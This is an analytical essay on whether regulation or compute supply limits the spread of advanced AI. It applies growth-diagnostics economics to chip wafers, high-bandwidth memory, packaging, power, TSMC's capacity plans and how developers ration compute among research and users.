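# Regulation or compute supply: which limits the spread of advanced AI systems

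## What it means for a constraint to bind, and where AI can be held up

Advanced AI systems run on large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. The computing power of these chips, or compute, is used both to build a system and to run it for its users. Developers want more compute than they can get, and governments have written rules on what developers may build, sell and let customers do. People who follow the industry disagree about whether the shortage or the rules do more to slow the spread of advanced AI. Some think neither matters much, because offices, hospitals and factories are slow to change how they work regardless of chip supply or regulation.

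People disagree partly because they are talking about different things. A company training a new AI system faces different obstacles from a bank that wants to use one to score loans.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from data in a long computation called training. Using the finished model to answer a request takes a much smaller computation called inference. There are four stages between the first experiment and the daily use of a model at work.

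| Stage | What happens | Main use of compute | Rules that act there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Researchers design and train new models | Experiments and training runs | Safety and documentation duties on developers |
| Release | A developer first offers a finished model to outside users in a given country | Testing, in small amounts | Tests, notices or approvals before launch |
| Deployment | The developer or a cloud company runs the model for its users | Inference | Rules on which cloud providers may handle which data |
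| Adoption | People and organisations use AI regularly in their work | Inference, usually on someone else's chips | Duties on sensitive uses such as hiring and credit |

Most of the compute used in AI development does not go into training the models that customers use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Releasing a finished model takes almost no compute. Offering an existing model in another country requires a decision and perhaps an official's consent, but few extra chips until customers arrive.

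A chip shortage affects an employer that buys access to a model over the internet only indirectly, through higher prices or limits on use, whereas rules can apply to the employer directly. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, attaches duties to "high-risk" uses, including recruitment and credit scoring. Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that the European Parliament approved in June postponed them, according to Perugini's *Europe’s regulatory double bind*.

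Some rules affect several stages at once because they limit compute itself. Export controls, which require government permission to send listed goods or services abroad, can keep chips out of a country, and slow building permits can delay the data centres that would house them. These rules are regulations that restrict the supply of compute, so an analyst could count them under either limit. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) sees the EU's real leverage over AI in faster permits for data centres, a larger grid and more available power. Someone who agrees could cite the same unbuilt data centre as evidence that Europe is short of compute or that it is over-regulated. It therefore helps to separate these rules from those that govern models and their uses.

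### Binding constraints and shadow prices

Suppose a country has enough chips to serve 100 users. Its permits would allow 140, and its organisations are ready for 120. Every user needs all three things, in fixed proportions, so the scarcest sets the total:

$$\text{users served} = \min(100,\ 140,\ 120) = 100$$

Adding chips for ten more users raises the total from 100 to 110, while adding permits or trained staff for ten more users leaves it at 100. Chips are the binding constraint here, meaning that loosening this limit alone would raise output, while loosening the others would not. A constraint's shadow price is the extra output from one more unit of it, which is one user for chips and zero for permits and trained staff.

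The binding constraint can change. When the chip supply reaches 120, the shadow price of chips drops to zero and organisations become the binding constraint, until they too are ready for 140. At exactly 120 the two limits tie, so loosening either one alone achieves nothing, though tightening either would do harm.

The example also shows why the severity of a rule is a poor guide to its effect. Regulators could cut the permits from 140 to 110 without anyone losing service. A further, smaller cut to 90 would make permits bind, and ten users would lose service. Someone who read only the rules couldn't tell which cut would have this effect.

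The idea of a shadow price comes from the mathematics of optimisation. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, put it to work on a practical puzzle: why had some countries reformed so much and grown so little? They treated each obstacle $j$ in an economy as a wedge $\tau_j$ between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the people who carry it out. The effect on welfare $u$ of a small change in that wedge is

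$$\frac{du}{d\tau_j} = -\lambda_j + \sum_i \lambda_i \frac{\partial(\mu^s_i - \mu^p_i)}{\partial \tau_j}$$

where $\mu^s_i$ and $\mu^p_i$ are the social and private values of activity $i$. The multiplier $\lambda_j$ is the shadow price, the direct gain from shrinking the wedge a little, and it is zero when the constraint does not bind. The sum collects the side effects on other distorted activities, which can add to the gain or even reverse it. Since those side effects are so hard to work out in advance, Hausmann and colleagues advise reformers to look for the largest $\lambda$. The largest $\tau$ may be a distraction. A country might tax foreign borrowing very heavily, and abolishing the tax would still do almost nothing if nobody there had a project worth borrowing for.

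In applying this method to poor countries, Hausmann and colleagues measure gains in welfare, whereas the shadow price in the chip example measures only gains in users. A safety rule may reduce the number of users and still leave society better off if it prevents harm that developers would not pay for themselves. Finding that a rule binds therefore shows that it slows AI, which may have been its purpose.

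### When one input can stand in for another

Fixed proportions are an extreme case. A company short of chips can hire engineers to make its software more efficient, or offer a smaller model. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$, and often use a production function in which it stays constant:

$$F(K, L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

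Here $K$ is compute, $L$ is labour and $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the fixed-proportions rule. When $\sigma$ is above one, the inputs replace each other easily.

In the middle case, $\sigma = 1$, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$. With equal weights ($\gamma = 1/2$), chips for 100 users and organisations ready for 120 give an output of $\sqrt{100 \times 120}$, or about 109.5 users. Chips for ten more users would add 5.3 to output, and readiness for ten more would add 4.5. Under fixed proportions, the gains were ten and zero. Both limits now have a positive shadow price, so the question becomes which one is worth more to loosen, and by how much, rather than which one binds.

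In AI development, better algorithms are the main substitute for chips. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of capability falls, ranging from 1.5-fold a year for the main phase of training at small scale to tenfold a year for the whole process. But they note that this progress has historically depended on ever more compute, which suggests that finding better algorithms itself depends partly on chips.

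How far researchers can replace compute is very uncertain. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Estimated with raw compute, $\sigma$ is about 2.6, which implies easy substitution. But models also grew, so an experiment near the scale of a company's best model needed more compute each year, and its price rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.1, statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which researchers and compute must be used in fixed proportions.

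The two results have very different practical implications. With $\sigma$ near zero, a developer short of experimental compute could double its research staff and gain nothing. At 2.6, it could make up for much of the shortage by hiring. Both estimates are weakly supported, because the data cover only 27 company-years and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was one third of training compute at every company in every year. The estimate for OpenAI cited above puts research compute closer to nine times training compute. The regressions would be unaffected if the assumed ratio were wrong by a constant factor, but Whitfill and Wu concede that the near-zero result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. More recent theory has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements and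 leaves a full account of compute's roles to later work.

Legal permission is probably the hardest input to replace. More chips can't make up for a missing approval, although a company can sometimes take its product to another country or redesign it so that the rule no longer applies.

### Caps, taxes and delays

The permits in the example act as a cap, which has no effect until activity reaches it and then prevents any further increase. Other rules work like a tax, making each user, product or company more expensive to serve, and others only make people wait. The same rule can do all three, but the effects add up differently.

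A rule that raises costs, as a tax does, may not slow the spread of AI if something else is scarce. Suppose the available chips can serve 100 customers, each of whom would pay at least €30 a month for a service that costs €20 to run. Whoever controls the chips keeps the difference. If a new rule adds €4 a month in compliance cost, meaning the money and staff time spent on meeting it, the service is still worth selling to all 100. The rule costs someone money but doesn't reduce output, at least until thinner margins discourage the purchase of more chips. If the rule adds €12 instead, the service costs €32, so it is no longer worth selling to customers who would pay only €30, and output falls. Many compliance costs are also fixed sums per company or product, which a large company can spread over millions of users, while a start-up has too few users to do this.

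Expected rules can bind too. In the growth equation that Hausmann and colleagues use, the tax on capital includes taxes that investors only expect. So if the maker of a recruitment tool expected to have to meet the EU's postponed high-risk duties later, those duties could in principle have held the tool back in 2026 without being in force.

How much a delay slows a project depends on whether it overlaps with other delays. If the chips for a new site take eighteen months to arrive and a permit takes twelve, the permit adds nothing as long as both waits run at the same time. If the builder can order chips only after getting the permit, the project takes thirty months. The effect of a delay also depends on how fast supply is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a rule that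 delayed every installation by seven months would halve the compute in operation at any given date. Delaying the release of one model by seven months would affect its users much less if a rival model did nearly the same work.

Export controls combine these forms. Exporters wait for licences, a refusal sets a cap, and buyers who find another route pay extra. The cap may also apply far up the supply chain. Huawei, a Chinese technology company that designs AI chips, needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside a chip's processor and feeds it data. The research group Epoch AI identifies the limited supply of HBM as the binding constraint on Huawei's production. It expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as Nvidia, the American market leader. American controls limit Huawei's ability both to improve its chips and to make more of them, so regulation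 is partly responsible for the shortage of parts in China.

### How to tell which constraint binds

Economists cannot observe a constraint's shadow price directly, so they look for symptoms. *Diagnostics before Prescription* (Rodrik, 2010) describes taking each suspected constraint in turn and asking what signal the economy would produce if that constraint were binding. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) developed the method for working analysts, and *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) adapts four tests from that work.

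If a constraint binds, its shadow price, meaning the value of relaxing it slightly, should be high. Brazil and El Salvador both saved little in the 1990s, but Hausmann and colleagues used interest rates to show that a lack of savings held back only Brazil. Brazil's overnight rate, after inflation, exceeded 30% in 1998. El Salvador lacked profitable things to invest in, so its lending rates were among the lowest in Latin America and its banks held more cash than local borrowers wanted. For compute, the equivalent evidence is the rental price of chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reports that an hour on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2023, costs more than it did several years ago, although computing power normally gets cheaper with time.

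Santos and Hani warn, however, that rationing, price ceilings and subsidies pull observed prices away from real scarcity. An AI company hides a shortage when it limits how often subscribers can use a model but leaves the fee unchanged. Evidence that compute is scarce is also much easier to collect than evidence that rules are tight, because chips have a rental market and permission to use AI in hiring does not. This favours the argument that compute is the limit. To estimate the shadow price of a rule, an analyst has to work out what companies spend on complying with it and what they give up because of it.

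Output should also change when a binding constraint changes. El Salvadorans abroad sent home much more money during the period that Hausmann and colleagues studied, which eased any shortage of savings. Domestic saving fell by almost the same amount, and investment did not rise. The postponement of Europe's high-risk duties allows a similar test. If those duties were holding employers and banks back, AI use in recruitment and credit scoring should now speed up relative to uses that the law does not list. Firms that still expect the duties to take effect would make the result harder to interpret.

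A third kind of evidence that a constraint binds is that people try to get round it. Epoch AI's account of Huawei's memory supply includes foreign stockpiles, slower substitutes and smuggled parts, which Huawei would not need if high-bandwidth memory were plentiful. Signs that a rule binds would be products designed to fall just outside a regulated category, or launches that begin in other countries. This evidence needs some care, because a constraint that is easy enough to get round no longer binds very hard.

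The last test compares those who need the scarce thing with those who can do without it. Santos and Hani list it as "camels and hippos", because a visitor who finds camels but no hippos in a desert could guess that water is short. If compute binds, services that use little of it per customer should do better than heavy users such as video generation. If the AI Act binds, uses it does not list should grow faster within Europe than uses it lists. If the difficulty lies in reorganising work, freelancers and young firms should be well ahead of large old companies that have access to the same models under the same laws.

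Comparisons within one country are more informative than comparisons between countries, where too many things differ at once. Europe has a far-reaching AI law and trails the United States and China, but The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* observes that Europe has also neglected capital, computing infrastructure, data and talent. The lag alone cannot show which of these factors, including the law, is responsible.

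Rodrik admits that such evidence rarely settles the matter and more often narrows the list of possible constraints. The binding constraint can also change over time. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002 exposed its weak institutions. Hausmann and colleagues conclude that growth raises the shadow prices of the constraints that remain. The AI supply chain has followed a similar pattern. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes how earlier shortages of chip packaging and data-centre power gave way to a shortage of the chips themselves.

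### The answers on offer

CNAS says compute is the binding constraint and reports that company leaders point to chip manufacturing as the limit on new capacity. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) also calls compute "the binding constraint on frontier capability".

Philip Meissner of ESCP Business School and the trade body DIGITALEUROPE both say that regulation binds, at least in Europe. Meissner argues that the AI Act may already be holding companies back. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), asks the EU to remove extra costs for makers of machinery and medical devices.

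ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race* identifies organisational change as the binding constraint, and called diffusion "the bottleneck for success" as early as 2023. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also identify organisational change as the binding constraint in their later essay *AI as Normal Technology*.

On one view, whether regulation or compute supply limits the spread of advanced AI depends on the stage and the place. This fits the work of Cunningham and colleagues, who look for bottlenecks to AI research in labour, data and several kinds of compute. They add that politics and regulation could substantially slow deployment even if research speeds up.

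## How chips, memory and power limit the supply of compute

Running an AI chip depends on several industries. A chip factory prints circuits onto a silicon disc called a logic wafer, which is then cut into dies. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a packaging plant joins the dies and memory into one component, and a data centre provides power and cooling. None of these inputs can replace another, because a die is useless without memory and a finished chip is useless without electricity. The supply of compute is therefore close to the fixed-proportions case, where the scarcest input sets the total.

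The scarcest input has changed several times since 2023. The dates in this table come from CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 policy paper.

| Step | Main suppliers | When it was tightest |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC of Taiwan, which makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips | 2026 |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, Micron of the United States | 2026 |
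| Packaging | TSMC, with some help from specialist packaging firms | 2023 |
| Powered data centres | Cloud companies, electricity utilities, makers of electrical equipment | 2024 and 2025 |

### Logic wafers

Nvidia, Google and Apple design chips but rely on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. Manufacturers name each generation of their process in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. The leading AI chips of 2026, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's TPUv7, come from TSMC's 3 nm lines. CNAS estimates that those lines ran at around 70% of capacity in early 2025 and have run near or above 100% since late 2025. TSMC exceeded 100% by running machines beyond their planned output and delaying maintenance.

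The lines filled up quickly because AI had been growing inside a much larger industry. AI companies used to get more wafers by outbidding smartphone makers, which worked as long as phones had plenty of wafers to give up. Suppose AI chips take 20% of a manufacturer's advanced wafers and need twice as many each year, while total capacity grows by 8% a year. After $t$ years, AI's share is

$$s_t = 0.20 \times \left(\frac{2}{1.08}\right)^t$$

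which gives 37% after one year and 69% after two. In the third year AI would need 127% of the wafers, so there would be too few even if phones got none. The 20% and the doubling are invented, but 8% is realistic. In October 2026 TSMC put the historical growth of its capacity in the middle to high single digits a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. That rate covers old processes as well as new ones, and TSMC plans to put most of its future growth into the new.

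TSMC's 2026 accounts show production shifting from smartphone chips to AI chips. In the first quarter, high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 61% of revenue and smartphones 26%, according to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). By the third quarter the shares were 68% and 21%, according to 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. AI chips can still take over wafer capacity used for phones, but less of that capacity remains.

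New chip factories, or fabs, take years to build. CNAS puts construction at two to four years, much of it spent on clean rooms, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts in April that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. According to 张, in *台积电法说会*, the building for TSMC's second Arizona fab was complete in April 2026, but production will start only in the third quarter of 2027, after TSMC has installed the machines, a schedule slightly ahead of the original plan. Two more 3 nm fabs should open in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, the first of them starting production in the first half of 2027. TSMC announced the second in October 2026, with production due in the first half of 2028, as Liu reports in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*. A fab in Japan is also due in 2028.

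In the meantime, TSMC is getting more output from its existing fabs. It is converting machines from 5 nm to 3 nm production, shifting work between processes and planning to close two old fabs to free up space. These measures seem to have helped a good deal. The 3 nm process accounted for 25% of wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 33% in the third, while total revenue rose from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both quarters, 3 nm sales grew by about 70% in half a year, though higher prices may explain part of that growth.

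Compute is growing faster still, because newer chips are more powerful. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce its TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures chips' power relative to Nvidia's H100. In March, a Broadcom executive had called TSMC's capacity a bottleneck that had "choked the supply chain in 2026". Limited capacity can hold output below demand even while output rises quickly.

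Raw computing power understates the growth for some purposes. Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power alone grew 2.6-fold. Its index also includes memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for inference.

### Memory

Phones, laptops and servers all use DRAM as their standard working memory. Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking several DRAM dies. How fast a chip can move data in and out of memory largely determines how well it runs a trained model, so demand for HBM rises as companies devote more compute to serving users. AI chipmakers at first got more memory as they had got more wafers, by buying a larger share of a big existing market. By 2026, AI accounted for most of the demand for DRAM, according to CNAS, so there was little room left to increase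 that share.

A gigabyte of HBM also takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, so a manufacturer that moves 10% of its wafers from DRAM to HBM produces about 7% fewer gigabytes in total. Each generation of AI chip uses more HBM than the last, but growth in the amount of data that fits on a wafer has stalled over the past decade. Increasing the memory supply now depends mostly on new fabs, which take years to build.

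HBM also competes with AI processors for TSMC's wafers. The bottom layer of an HBM stack, the base die, is a logic chip, and TSMC lists base dies among the products that use its 3 nm process. A memory maker with plenty of DRAM could still run short of base dies, because they are made on the fullest production lines in the logic industry.

Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, and prices for flash memory, which servers use for long-term storage, rose by more than 300%. Makers of consumer electronics paid these prices too, and analysts cited by CNAS expected the shortage to shrink the PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. Rising component prices were still hurting cheaper electronics in July, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Kwak Noh-jung, SK Hynix's chief executive, has said the shortage could last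 until 2030.

### Packaging

Nearly every major AI chip goes through a TSMC process called CoWoS, which mounts the dies and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on one base. In 2023, TSMC had too little CoWoS capacity to package all the finished dies and memory into chips. It has expanded capacity greatly since then, and SemiAnalysis now describes that capacity as "tight but easing".

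But packaging is still in short supply. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because of limited CoWoS capacity. Wei described packaging capacity as "very tight" in April, and TSMC is passing some of the work to outside firms. Packages are also getting bigger. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the area that a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, and is developing versions nine and fourteen times that area. Larger packages bend more easily and are harder to cool. If the new fabs deliver wafers faster than packaging lines can handle these designs, packaging could again become the tightest step, as it was in 2023.

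### Powered data centres

A finished chip needs a building, cooling and electricity, which comes from the grid or dedicated generators through transformers and switchgear. CNAS identifies power as the most common constraint on AI's growth in 2024 and 2025. Grid connections and permits depend partly on regulation.

The main limit differs between companies and changes over time. Microsoft still described energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that their limit had moved from power to chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the bottleneck "goes back and forth". Whether a company is short of chips or of powered data centers depends on which it has already contracted for.

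One shortage can also lead to another. A company that expects to be short of power orders fewer chips because it could not run them. The chipmaker sees weaker demand and builds less, so there are too few chips when the power arrives. CNAS describes this interaction in general terms and does not measure it, but it may partly explain why chips became the tighter limit so soon after two years of worry about electricity.

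It is hard to tell from outside whether chips or power are scarcer. Neither high rental prices for chips nor cloud providers having no spare capacity shows which, and the rental price also covers the building and electricity. If power were clearly scarcer, customers would be storing chips they could not plug in and asking TSMC to delay deliveries. TSMC says it sees no slowdown in demand. In October it told analysts that it had weighed cloud companies' spending plans against their finances, the progress of their data centres and the power available, and that demand still exceeded supply. 박 reports that it had also sent teams to the United States to check on power and construction.

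Power may be almost as tight a limit as chips, though. American AI companies rely partly on data centres in allied countries, and CNAS thinks that losing access to them could make power the main limit again. In that case, a sudden increase in chips would add less computing capacity than the current shortage suggests, because there would soon be too little electricity to run many of them.

### Why manufacturers built too little

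Spending on AI chips soared after ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, yet TSMC and the main memory makers each invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. Because fabs take years to build, those decisions did much to determine how many wafers would be available in 2026.

Chip manufacturers had just been through a shortage followed by a glut. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, carmakers and electronics companies cancelled chip orders because they expected a slump. When their sales recovered, other customers had taken the manufacturing capacity, and the shortage cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion in revenue in 2021. Buyers then ordered the same chips twice to make sure they got some. Manufacturers expanded to meet these orders and were left with idle capacity and heavy losses when the duplicate orders disappeared.

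Memory makers have more reason than most to be careful about adding capacity. Repeated gluts have reduced the number of significant producers from over 20 in the 1990s to three. Those three were losing money on memory in 2023 and 2024, so they cut investment in new fabs when, in hindsight, they should have raised it.

A manufacturer can be quite rational and still leave its customers short. Suppose a unit of capacity costs $c$ and earns $m$ if someone wants it. The manufacturer does not know what demand $D$ will be, so it keeps adding capacity $K$ until the expected earnings of one more unit, $m \times P(D > K)$, have fallen to $c$. It therefore stops where

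$$P(D > K) = \frac{c}{m}$$

If $c$ is half of $m$, the manufacturer stops building when the chance of a shortage is still 50%. A cloud company that would lose much more than $m$ by going without chips would want a larger fab, but the manufacturer doesn't count those losses unless the cloud company helps pay for the fab.

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, most of it in AI infrastructure. Much of that plan depends on wafers from TSMC, which planned to invest less than a tenth as much. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that a careless expansion would be a disaster for the company.

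TSMC is now investing much more. It invested a total of $101 billion from 2023 to 2025. In January 2026 it planned to invest $52 to $56 billion that year, and in July it raised the plan to between $60 and $64 billion. Analysts' forecasts for 2027 average about $75 billion. 张 reports that TSMC is building or equipping about 20 fabs at once, compared with the usual four or five. So the limit on wafers in 2026 comes partly from physics and construction, and partly from bets that a few companies made in 2023 and 2024 and are now reversing.

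### Buying compute years ahead

Paying more is less likely to get a buyer served first for AI chips than in most markets, because other customers have often already reserved the output. By March 2026 customers had booked TSMC's 2 nm capacity through 2028, and they had fully booked its planned fourth fab in Arizona before construction began. Memory makers also commit much of their production under long contracts. Once all of the next year's wafers are reserved, a buyer who offers more can get them only if an existing customer agrees to give up its place. This is what CNAS means when it describes extra capacity as unavailable at any price.

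TSMC also chooses which customers to serve. It reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, and Google reportedly missed its 2026 production target because it had not reserved enough. According to CNAS, TSMC holds back capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when they pay less. But Wei told analysts in April that TSMC does not "play favorites among our customers". The two claims are hard to reconcile unless TSMC regards a customer's record as a neutral way to judge whether its orders are real.

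Wei also said in April that TSMC does not change its prices dramatically. If so, wafers sell for less than the most eager buyers would pay, and their price understates their shadow price, as Santos and Hani warn about rationed goods in general. TSMC's operating margin was still high, at 58.7% in the third quarter, and the company may be showing less restraint. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, cites supply chain sources who thought the October call showed TSMC using its bargaining power more openly.

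Customers who hold capacity can move it between products. In March 2026, Nvidia switched TSMC capacity from its older H200 chip to Vera Rubin chips for American buyers, after H200 sales to China stalled over export rules. Others are trying to create their own supplier. Elon Musk plans a factory called Terafab, and TSMC is discussing whether it could also use some of that capacity, on condition that TSMC runs it.

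Cloud companies also sell capacity ahead of time. In October 2026, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had sold out for 2026 and largely sold out for 2027. "A good chunk" of 2028 was also sold, according to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*. Jassy was referring to large blocks of capacity that customers commit to in advance. AWS reserves some capacity for customers who rent by the hour and for its own service for running AI models.

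That reserve does not seem very large. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that users have had trouble renting even ordinary AWS servers on demand and have met similar limits at other providers. Ordinary servers run on general-purpose processors (CPUs) rather than AI chips. AI agents use CPUs heavily when they browse the web or run other software, and in July TSMC described a revival in demand for CPUs. These processors also compete for advanced wafers, so the shortage may be spreading to customers who do not use AI.

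### Interested witnesses and inflated orders

Much of the evidence for a chip shortage comes from people with a commercial interest in reporting one. CNAS lists sixteen statements by industry leaders, all of whom work for companies that make chips, run data centres or build AI systems. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI and Anthropic would earn four times as much with twice the compute, but Nvidia sells them that compute, so one would expect him to say this. When a cloud company blames limited supply, it is also telling investors that it has plenty of customers. CNAS has its own reason to emphasise the shortage, which it uses to argue for keeping chips away from China.

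TSMC also has an incentive not to admit that it is the bottleneck, because admitting it gives customers a reason to try Samsung or Intel. Wei sounded uncomfortable with the role in June, when he told reporters, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

Inflated orders are a more serious problem. If two cloud companies each need 100,000 chips and expect to receive half of what they ask for, both will order 200,000. The manufacturer then receives orders for 400,000 chips when the companies need only 200,000. As soon as supply improves, both companies get what they need and cancel the rest, so the shortage can look worst shortly before it ends. Wei's remark in November 2025 that demand was running at about three times TSMC's output is the kind of figure that inflated orders distort. In *The AI infrastructure paradox*, Forss (2026) calls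 announced demand a poor guide to durable investment.

TSMC tries to guard against this by asking its customers' customers, mainly the cloud companies, what they plan to build. That should expose a chip designer that pads its orders. It is less likely to reveal when two cloud companies each plan a data centre for the same AI developer because both expect to win its business. TSMC now checks on actual construction, which should catch some of these cases.

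Prices paid and factory output are better evidence of demand than orders, because duplicate orders cost little if the buyer can cancel them. Memory buyers paid several times the old price, and TSMC ran its lines past their planned limits. Some buyers may have been stockpiling, which would raise prices and fill factories without any immediate use for the chips, but large idle stocks are hard to reconcile with cloud providers having trouble supplying even ordinary servers. Inflated orders probably exaggerate the shortage, especially for later years, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

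Demand could also fall for reasons unrelated to chips. In the week of TSMC's October results, investors were worried about the returns on AI spending and how companies would finance it. The shares and bonds of CoreWeave, a cloud company and a large customer of Nvidia, fell sharply, as did the shares of Samsung and SK Hynix. If lenders pulled back, cloud companies would order less, and compute supply could stop being the main limit on the spread of AI before any new fabs opened.

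### When supply might catch up

CNAS expected the shortage to last at least through the end of 2026, and it attributed to Wei a forecast that from 2027 "supply can meet demand". The transcript of the April call does not support this attribution. A JPMorgan analyst asked whether supply would still fall short in 2027, and TSMC's head of investor relations rephrased the question as when "supply can meet the demand". Wei replied that new fabs take two to three years and that he expected supply "to continue to be very tight". The analyst concluded that 2027 would be tight too, and Wei did not correct him. Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* also took the call to mean shortages in 2027 and beyond.

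TSMC's later statements have been more pessimistic about supply. In July Wei said the capacity gap was far larger than outsiders imagined, according to TechNews' *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景* (2026). In October the company forecast that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. It also said chipmaking equipment was still in tight supply, although in July it had expected no bottlenecks to its expansion. On 23 November, at a meeting Taiwan's premier called to steady confidence in the economy, a senior TSMC executive dismissed short-term market swings. Advanced capacity was still short of demand, according to DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026).

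Wafer supply should first ease substantially in 2028. If TSMC keeps to its schedule, all four new 3 nm fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan will have started production by the end of that year, and the earliest should be close to full output. Memory supply may take longer to ease, if Kwak is right about 2030.

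## How a compute shortage reaches developers and users

TSMC's new fabs will not do much to relieve the shortage before 2028. Until then, a developer that cannot rent more chips has to divert chips from its own research or from serving customers.

### Research or customers

Lennart Heim, who co-founded Epoch AI and formerly led compute research at a RAND centre, divides a developer's compute into research and development (R&D) compute and serving compute, which is used for inference. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, he says recent reports put the R&D share at "something like 60 percent". Heim does not name a company, but the figure matches Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The inference figure is rough, because Epoch AI calculated it from reported revenue and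 profit margin. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two uses in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

A developer that moves chips from research to serving customers earns more now but runs fewer experiments. Its next model comes later or improves less, and customers may never know what they missed. Moving chips the other way does harm sooner, because paying customers run into limits and some of them leave. A developer that weighs the two well will divide its chips so that one more would add the same value in either use. A shortage therefore slows both development and deployment, although the public sees only the slower deployment.

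People disagree about how easily developers can move chips between running experiments and serving users. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Heim described a constant internal competition for compute and wondered whether developers ran experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT. A reader objected that research teams receive fixed budgets in advance and queue enough experiments to keep their chips almost fully busy. Both could be right if managers fix the budgets for some months and then revise them.

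Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI probably can't redirect to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that this compute is up to a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet.

### How developers limit use

In late March 2026, some of Claude's heaviest users reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that their sessions would use up the allowance faster at peak hours. It also stopped some outside tools, including OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Several weeks earlier, the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had said the company had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. The service was also failing more often. In April, Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that the outages were pushing some business customers to competitors.

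Someone who pays $20 a month and gets half as many answers as before is paying twice as much for each one. Heim explains that flat fees suit most internet services because a heavy user costs them little more than a light one, whereas using AI ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much. He thinks companies prefer usage limits to higher fees for now so that everyone can still use the product, but he expects them to raise prices eventually.

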